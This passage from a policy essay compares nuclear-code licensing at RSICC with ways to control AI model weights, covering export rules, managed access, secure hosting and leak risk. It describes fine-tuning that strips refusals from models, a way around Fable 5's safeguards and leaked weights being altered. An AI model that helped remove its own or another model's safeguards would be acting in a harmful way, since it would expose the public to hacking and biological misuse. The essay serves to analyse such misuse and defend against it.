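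Providers can make distillation harder by verifying identities, limiting each account's usage and looking for accounts that behave alike. Fable 5 includes monitoring for distillation, according to TechSpot. Providers can't prevent distillation completely while they sell answers, because customers can use any answer to train another model.

### Weights on a government supercomputer

At least one company, OpenAI, has placed a model's weights on a government computer. In January 2025 it announced that it would install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, where MCNP was developed. The model was for scientists there and at the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia national laboratories. It was installed later that year, and Los Alamos moved Venado to a classified network.

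This arrangement doesn't fit neatly into any of the four forms in the table. The laboratory has the file, but individual scientists only use the model, much as a licensed user runs MCNP on a university cluster. OpenAI loses its usual ability to see what people ask, because a company can't normally monitor a classified network from outside. It relies on the laboratory to decide who gets an account and to protect the file.

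### US law on exporting weights

The United States briefly had an export control written specifically for model weights. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS, issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of the rule concerned the advanced chips used to train and run AI models, but it also created an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) for weights, 4E091.

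The classification covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, explained the main exceptions:

- Models whose weights were already widely available were exempt.
- Closed models were exempt if they were less powerful than the best open model, even above the threshold.
- Companies with headquarters in the United States and certain allied countries could export controlled weights without a licence, except to a country under an arms embargo.

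The rule exempted closed models weaker than the best open model, so each better open model would have narrowed the control. BIS therefore accepted the argument about available substitutes that the Energy Department had rejected for reactor technology in 2015. The rule also set security conditions for storing the most advanced American weights abroad, to protect them from theft.

Companies were due to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule by 15 May 2025. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that Jeffery Kessler, the Trump administration's head of BIS, told officials that month not to enforce it. His instruction didn't repeal the rule, and after GAO examined the policy, the law firm Pillsbury advised that the rule was still legally in effect. For well over a year, companies therefore had to decide how far to follow a control on model weights that the government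 had said it wouldn't enforce.

BIS ended the uncertainty on 19 November 2026 with a rule that formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including ECCN 4E091. The rule also restricts remote use of advanced chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries. The threshold is 12 million units on the government's scale of processing performance, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

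The new rule changes how BIS treats hosted services. BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the rule a significant exception to that guidance and describes doubts about whether Congress has given BIS the authority to impose it. The restriction depends on how much computing power a foreign company rents. It doesn't license the use of a particular model, so it doesn't regulate who can query Astra or Fable.

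As of December 2026, US export regulations no longer have a classification for model weights. General rules still apply, so an American company can't send its weights to a sanctioned organisation or knowingly help a foreign weapons programme. Published weights are mostly outside export control, just as published nuclear software is outside Part 810. The company that owns a closed model decides whether to sell access to a foreign customer, and in most cases it can also send the weights abroad without asking the government first.

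## Which parts of the RSICC system would work for model weights?

RSICC's rules would work best for a model that stays on a guarded computer and has a few thousand specialist users. They would work worst for weights copied to people's own machines, where a licensee can change the model almost as easily as run it. They also wouldn't work for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

Nobody seems to have published a comparison between MCNP's licensing and the control of model weights, so matching the two is mostly inference. The nearest work compares AI with nuclear materials. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) likens training a model to enriching uranium, because each depends on an input that is hard to produce and that governments could regulate (chips for AI, uranium for nuclear energy). But it finds "no obvious parallels in nuclear proliferation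 to the release of model weights", and adds that access to weapon design information has often not been enough for proliferation.

MCNP is arguably a parallel to model weights, since it is a controlled file that its holders can copy. But a thief would still need plutonium or enriched uranium, which other controls protect, to build a weapon with MCNP's help, whereas a thief with stolen weights may need only computers to use them for hacking. A few leaks are therefore less serious for RSICC's system than they would be for a system that controls a dangerous AI model.

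The table's verdicts on the features are rough inferences from how the two kinds of file work, and no AI company or regulator has endorsed them.

| RSICC feature | Model on its developer's computers | Copy of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Named licensees | Works if people don't share accounts | Shows who received a copy |
| Nationality screening | Possible, but excludes many legitimate users | Possible for small groups |
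| End-use statement | Works for specialists | Nobody can check it |
| Ban on redistribution | Hardly needed, as users have no file | Depends on the licensee's word |
| One licence per version | The developer can switch off old versions | Old copies keep working |
| Source, executable and server | Only the server has a counterpart | One file does the work of both source and executable |
| Retained logs | Works | None, unless the copy is on a monitored machine |
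| One distributor | The developer is already the distributor | Possible for lending to researchers |
| Government review of hard cases | Possible, but there is no agreed standard | The same |

### Who the licensee would be

RSICC licenses individuals, which makes sense for a program that one engineer can run on a laptop. Small AI models can also run on a laptop, as programmers showed by adapting the leaked LLaMA files, but the largest can't. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). If each parameter takes one byte, the file is 2.8 terabytes, and just holding it in memory would take 35 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes each.

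Only organisations own machines like that, and their administrators can open the files. A licence for large weights would therefore have to bind the organisation, as Idaho's does, and name every person with access. It would be stricter than RSICC's but would apply to far fewer sites.

For hosted models, *Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes that research institutions vouch for their own people and take responsibility for vetting them, an idea borrowed from banks' "know your customer" checks against money laundering. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether AI models refuse dangerous biology questions, explains why this is difficult. People share login details, institutions differ in how well they supervise their staff, and checking someone's identity doesn't reveal their intentions.

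RSICC has the same problem with intent. It has less of a problem with shared logins, because a person who wants to share MCNP can copy the code instead.

### Screening by nationality

In June 2026 the US government tried to restrict two AI models by nationality, and the restriction lasted less than three weeks. The order reached Anthropic on 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and barred every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no way to check its users' nationality, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*, so it switched both models off for everyone.

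The US government first restored access to Mythos 5 for about 100 American organisations, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). It lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic promised to look for security risks and deal with them. The dispute started when Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, though Anthropic argued that other public models could do the same things.

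RSICC can screen by nationality because it asks requesters for every citizenship they hold before it sends them anything. An AI company could also ask when people sign up, but it would have to trust the answers or check passports. The order was also cruder than Part 810. It had no equivalent of Appendix A, so it treated a British hospital the same as a Russian arms maker. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. They recommend that countries without leading AI companies keep open-weight models in reserve. If allies follow this advice, nationality rules will push some of them towards models that nobody monitors.

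Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, raise an objection based more on safety than fairness. Testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon can produce information that export law already controls. Sharing that information with a Canadian colleague in the same office may count as a deemed export. A licence can take a month or more, while competition pushes companies to finish their tests in weeks. A company can wait for the licence, leave out its foreign experts, or risk breaking the law. OpenAI complained to the White House about this in October 2025 and asked for general authorizations for such tests.

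Bloomfield and colleagues would keep the controls, arguing that they also give companies a reason to test, since a company might be making an illegal export if its public model gives a foreigner controlled information. They propose an exemption for approved organisations. It could cover only foreigners from low-risk countries and require staff screening, retained records and audits. This is close to how RSICC uses Appendix A, although they don't mention RSICC. Commerce already lets companies share some biological technology without a licence in the Australia Group, 43 countries that cooperate against chemical and biological weapons.

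A country list speeds up licensing for applicants from the countries on it, but it is a poor guide to individuals, as the case of the Idaho employee bound for South Korea showed. For a few thousand researchers, a reviewer could check each person's record and use the country list only to decide which applications need a longer look.

### Stated purposes, and logs to check them against

End-use statements suit MCNP because the code does one kind of calculation, and reviewers can compare each statement with the list of sensitive activities in Part 810. Someone who signs up for a chatbot may use it for tax questions, programming and advice about a sick dog, and couldn't list all these uses in advance.

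Biological AI tools are a closer match. They predict or design biological molecules, such as variants of a virus that carries gene therapy into cells, and their users are mostly specialists with a particular project. MCNP can't refuse a request, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that large biological models also can't refuse one or recognize a user's intent, so preventing their misuse depends mostly on outside controls.

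The most detailed proposal for these tools is *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. It sorts tools into four levels of risk and sets easier conditions for hosted access than for the full model.

| Risk level | Who may have the full model | Who may use it on a host's computers |
|---|---|---|
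| 1, very low | Everyone | Everyone |
| 2, low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
| 3, medium | Those with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Those with a specific project that requires it | Those with a reason to use it |

Their example of level 1 is a model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules. Their example of level 4 is a model trained on the genomes of dangerous pathogens and validated with new experiments on how variants behave. For level 2, the host checks the applicant's email address and affiliation. For level 3, it might also check a passport, hold a video call or look up the applicant's publications. For level 4, it checks the project, for example by reading the grant documents or calling a colleague who knows about the work. Calling a colleague would be a stronger check than RSICC's usual reliance on the applicant's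 own account.

The vaccine funder CEPI plans tiered access of this kind for the data and tools on its pandemic preparedness platform. But EBRC's *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (2025) warns that, without a clear account of the threats, nobody can say which tools should have managed access or who should run it. RSICC never faced this problem, because Congress and the Energy Department had already decided which nuclear activities were sensitive. Carter and Butchello offer a list of misuse scenarios as a starting point, but acknowledge that no established best practices exist for rating the tools.

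The proposal also comes after many high-risk tools have been released openly. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one study in which 23% of the best biological tools had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. In another study, only 3% of 375 tools had any safeguards. Managed access can still help with new tools, especially those whose developers rely on unpublished experimental data.

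A host can compare a user's stated purpose with what the user does, as RSICC can on its secure server. But a request to a chatbot can reveal much less than an MCNP input file. According to Anthropic, the technique behind the June order amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular program's code and fix its flaws. Defenders make that request every day, so a log of it wouldn't show whether the person meant to repair the flaws or exploit them.

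Patterns over time are more useful. *Know Your Scientist* recommends looking for activity that doesn't fit a researcher's declared purpose, and several of Carter and Butchello's interviewees thought that even counting queries would expose some unusual users. A vaccine researcher who suddenly sends 50,000 requests about an unrelated toxin would stand out. This monitoring works only if the host keeps the weights, because the host can't see the logs of someone running a private copy.

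### The ban on passing copies on

Only a signature stops most RSICC customers from giving MCNP to a friend. Carter and Butchello would rely on signatures too. Their licences would forbid any further sharing of tools at levels 3 and 4. They suggest asking for a real signature because a click on "I agree" is easy to ignore.

Two model leaks suggest that this isn't enough. Meta's licence didn't prevent the LLaMA leak, and a Mistral model leaked after the company shared it with business partners. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish cite the Mistral leak in *Take SCIFs, it's dangerous to go alone*, and regard sharing weights with an auditor as essentially the same risk.

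MCNP may have stayed under control longer partly because few people want it. A leaked copy is useful to nuclear engineers and physicists, most of whom can get the code lawfully and would risk their careers by using a leaked one. Many thousands of hobbyists would like a leading AI model, and each one who downloads it by torrent helps to spread it. This is a guess about motives, but if it's right, RSICC's apparent success with a written promise doesn't carry over to weights.

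Alec Muffett, in *"Securing Model Weights" considered pointless*, expects any attempt to secure weights to fail. He compares it with efforts to control Unix source code, strong cryptography, and copied music and films, and thinks that protecting weights will matter less as models improve. His comparisons are fair for files that thousands of people hold, but less so for a file that has never left its developer's computers.

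It also matters whether a thief could get something just as good for free. The British and American government institutes that test AI models compared Kimi K3, an open-weight model, with the leading closed ones in July 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski report the results:

- On 41 recent flaws in V8, a widely used JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 never got as far as running code of its choice on the target. The best closed models managed this on 20 on average.
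- On a simulated attack on a company's network with 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the leading American models reached 28.5.

A leak of the closed models would therefore have given attackers abilities that they couldn't download at the time. Woodward and Rogoyski caution that the testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, so ordinary customers wouldn't see the same performance. But a thief with the weights wouldn't face those safeguards either, so the tests are the right comparison for judging a leak. The gap between closed and downloadable models may have narrowed since.

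### Licences for one version

RSICC's rule that each licence covers one version has a clearer security purpose for AI than for MCNP. A new version of MCNP mostly corrects and extends the old one, while a new AI model may have dangerous abilities that the previous one lacked. Vetting people again for each model would let the distributor consider whether they should have access to those abilities.

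But the rule gets harder to apply once people have the weights. They can retrain a model in a weekend and produce a new one with no version number or licence. RSICC's ban on sharing variants would cover a retrained copy, but probably not a model that someone distilled from the original's answers. Hosting the model avoids unlicensed retrained copies and lets the developer retire an old version for everyone at once. But researchers would then lose old versions they need to repeat earlier experiments.

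### Why weights have no executable

Most RSICC customers have access only to the executable. Compiling a program discards most of what would help a person understand it, so they can run MCNP but would struggle to change it. Model weights have no comparable form, because running a model uses the same numbers that training adjusts.

A model's calculation consists largely of steps in which the computer multiplies a list of numbers by a table of weights, W:

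output = W × input

The computer needs W to do this. Anyone who has W can add a table of changes, C:

output = (W + C) × input

A user can find a useful C with little compute by using a method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA makes C by multiplying a table of 4,096 rows and 8 columns by one of 8 rows and 4,096 columns. The user trains only these two tables, which together contain 65,536 numbers, 0.4% as many as W.

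This is often enough to change how a model behaves. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that fine-tuning has already removed safeguards from open-weight models and restored access to hazardous information about pandemic agents.

Developers could withhold the training data and training program, which are the closest thing to MCNP's source code. That would stop recipients from rebuilding the model from scratch, but not from altering the weights they already have.

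For model weights, the nearest equivalent to an executable is a copy inside a locked system. Carter and Butchello suggest protected computers on which people can work with the weights but can't export them. Volkov and colleagues propose that auditors inspect models in secure reading rooms, like those governments use for classified documents. They also recommend borrowing security practices from the nuclear industry.

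A system like this can offer more levels of access than RSICC's server does. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) distinguishes black-box access (questions and answers only), grey-box access (a partial view of the internal calculations) and white-box access, which also includes the weights, training data and development records.

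The weights file is easier to protect because it is so large. If the server could send out only one million bits per second, Kimi K3's 2.8 terabytes would take 259 days to copy out. That limit would still allow about 125,000 characters of text per second, far more than a researcher can read. An intruder might lift the limit or steal a disk, so the limit can only be one protection among several.

### One distributor, and someone to decide hard cases

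RSICC can act as a single distributor because laboratories deposit their codes with it for free. AI companies compete with one another, and RAND, an American research organisation, calls a company's weights its "crown jewels". Few would deposit them with a shared distributor, and one that held several companies' best models would be an obvious target for thieves. An office that only lent weights to researchers, with the developer's agreement, seems more realistic.

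There are also objections to having a US national laboratory run it. Staff at these laboratories told Carter and Butchello that they could host very large models and vet users. But other participants thought foreign scientists might not trust the platform, and that some researchers might hide their identities for fear of intimidation or funding cuts.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that a developer in a US-led partnership transfer weights to licensed organisations in the participating countries, which could adapt the model and host it for users there. This would make access less dependent on one government, but each organisation would be another place the weights could leak from.

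RSICC sends its hard cases to NNSA. For AI, NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications, has considered letting a government agency review and approve the licences under which developers release weights. The difficulty is choosing the test that agency would apply. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two. The first is whether a model adds to what an adversary can already get elsewhere, and the second is only whether the model has a dangerous ability. Hoefer thinks there are serious arguments for both, since controls on what everyone already has impose a heavy burden for little benefit, but a government that waits for proof of something new may act too late. He also doubts that agencies have the expertise for the first test, and expects them to move towards the second because it's easier.

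Under Part 810, the Secretary of Energy considers whether comparable help is available elsewhere only for technology that the rule already covers. An AI rule could do the same, using published criteria to judge what adversaries can get elsewhere. Hoefer says no such criteria exist, even though the government already tests leading models before release.

Any compulsory scheme in the United States would also face a constitutional challenge. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that the First Amendment probably doesn't protect weights themselves, but that restricting open release or hosted access would still be a prior restraint, a government bar on speech before it happens, which American courts rarely allow. It also argues that Congress would have to grant the authority, and cites the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for classifying AI research. A voluntary loan avoids much of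 this, because the developer could have kept the weights to itself.

### How many people could it vet?

RSICC's ordinary fee is $940 a request, so vetting one million people at that rate would cost $940 million. This overstates the cost of the checks, because the fee also covers the archive and customer support. The extra $242 charge for an extended review is a better guide to the added cost of close scrutiny, and would total $242 million for a million people. At about 5,000 packages a year, RSICC would need about 200 years to handle a million requests.

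Anthropic described Fable 5 as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". RSICC's fee for even 100 million of them would total $94 billion. An automated passport check would presumably cost far less, but it would verify only a name and nationality, without reviewing each person's employer and purpose.

Far fewer people need the weights. Hurel and colleagues mention a handful of specialist evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research, as well as government bodies like Britain's AI Security Institute, which assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Nobody seems to have counted them all. Suppose evaluators, academic safety researchers and laboratory staff together number 3,000.

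| Group | People | Cost at RSICC's extended rate of $1,182 |
|---|---|---|
| People who might need the weights (a guess) | 3,000 | $3.5 million |
| The same people, vetted for four models a year | 3,000 | $14.2 million |
| One million users of a service | 1,000,000 | $1.18 billion |

Four models a year would mean 12,000 requests, more than twice RSICC's present load, so licensing each version separately would soon become the main burden. An office of perhaps 15 people could still handle this if they worked as fast as RSICC's six staff. OpenAI's Daybreak programme has thousands of security professionals, which is also about the right number to vet individually.

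The estimate covers only models that would otherwise stay closed. Many companies and students already build on open weights, and licensing all these users would bring back the problem of scale.

### A safety institute lends a model

Suppose a developer won't publish a model because of its hacking capabilities, but lends it to a government safety institute that may admit outside researchers. The institute copies RSICC's rules where they work, and the rest of the design is invented.

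Wanjiru is a Kenyan citizen with a research post at a Canadian university. She wants to know whether a little extra training removes the model's refusals, and whether the change leaves a trace in its internal calculations that a developer could look for. To find out, she has to retrain the model and inspect those calculations.

Wanjiru registers with her university email address and lists her citizenships, employer and funder. Her end-use statement says, "I will fine-tune the model on 500 examples and measure how often it refuses hacking requests before and after." A staff member checks her passport on a video call, reads two of her papers and phones a colleague who knows the project. Her university also signs the licence, so that it too has to answer for a breach.

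Kenya isn't on the institute's list of countries for quick approval, so her request goes to a panel that includes government officials. The panel must apply published criteria and decide within 30 days, whereas Part 810 applicants have waited months at this stage. It approves her for two years of this kind of work, so the next model needs only a short check. Bloomfield and colleagues describe similar multiyear licences in export law.

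The panel then works out the least access she needs for the experiment. She gets an account on the institute's isolated server, where she can retrain the model and read its internal calculations without needing her own copy. The institute records her commands, and staff check each file before it leaves the server. Her results are a few tables and graphs, so the check takes minutes.

By the end of her project, Wanjiru has made a version of the model that no longer refuses harmful requests, so it is more dangerous than the one she borrowed. MCNP users seldom turn the code into something more dangerous. The institute has to treat the new version as part of the loan and delete it when she finishes, unless the panel wants to keep it for further tests. Her account closes when the project ends, and she has to submit a short report before she can renew it, as Idaho's supercomputer users do.

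### A leak

Ten laboratories have experiments that need more chips than the institute owns, so it lends each of them a copy of the model. The institute puts a different hidden mark in each copy by changing some of the weights very slightly. Four yes-or-no changes give 16 combinations, enough to tell ten copies apart. The institute repeats the pattern in thousands of places because people often round a model's weights to make the file smaller, and rounding could erase a faint mark.

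One night an administrator at one of the laboratories copies the file to a drive and posts it online. Somebody notices the next morning. Within hours, the institute uses the mark to identify which laboratory the copy came from. The laboratory's login records narrow the police's suspects to three administrators, and the institute suspends the laboratory.

None of this gets the file back. By the afternoon, strangers have removed the model's refusals using much the same method as Wanjiru, and a smaller version is running on rented chips.

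A thief who stole Wanjiru's password would have got much less. They could have used the model only until someone noticed and the institute closed the account, and the institute would have had a record of everything they typed.

The number of copies therefore matters more than the quality of the paperwork. If each copy has the same chance *p* of leaking in a year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* copies leaks that year is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The leak rate *p* is hypothetical.

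| Copies lent | Each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking | Each has a 1 in 100 chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 200 | 18% | 87% |
| 3,000 | 95% | Almost certain |

If the institute gave all 3,000 researchers their own copy, as RSICC does with MCNP, it would have to expect a leak even if they were all very careful. With ten copies and the higher rate, it would accept about a one-in-ten chance each year of accidentally publishing the model. It should therefore test the model as thoroughly before lending a copy as it would before publishing it, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b.
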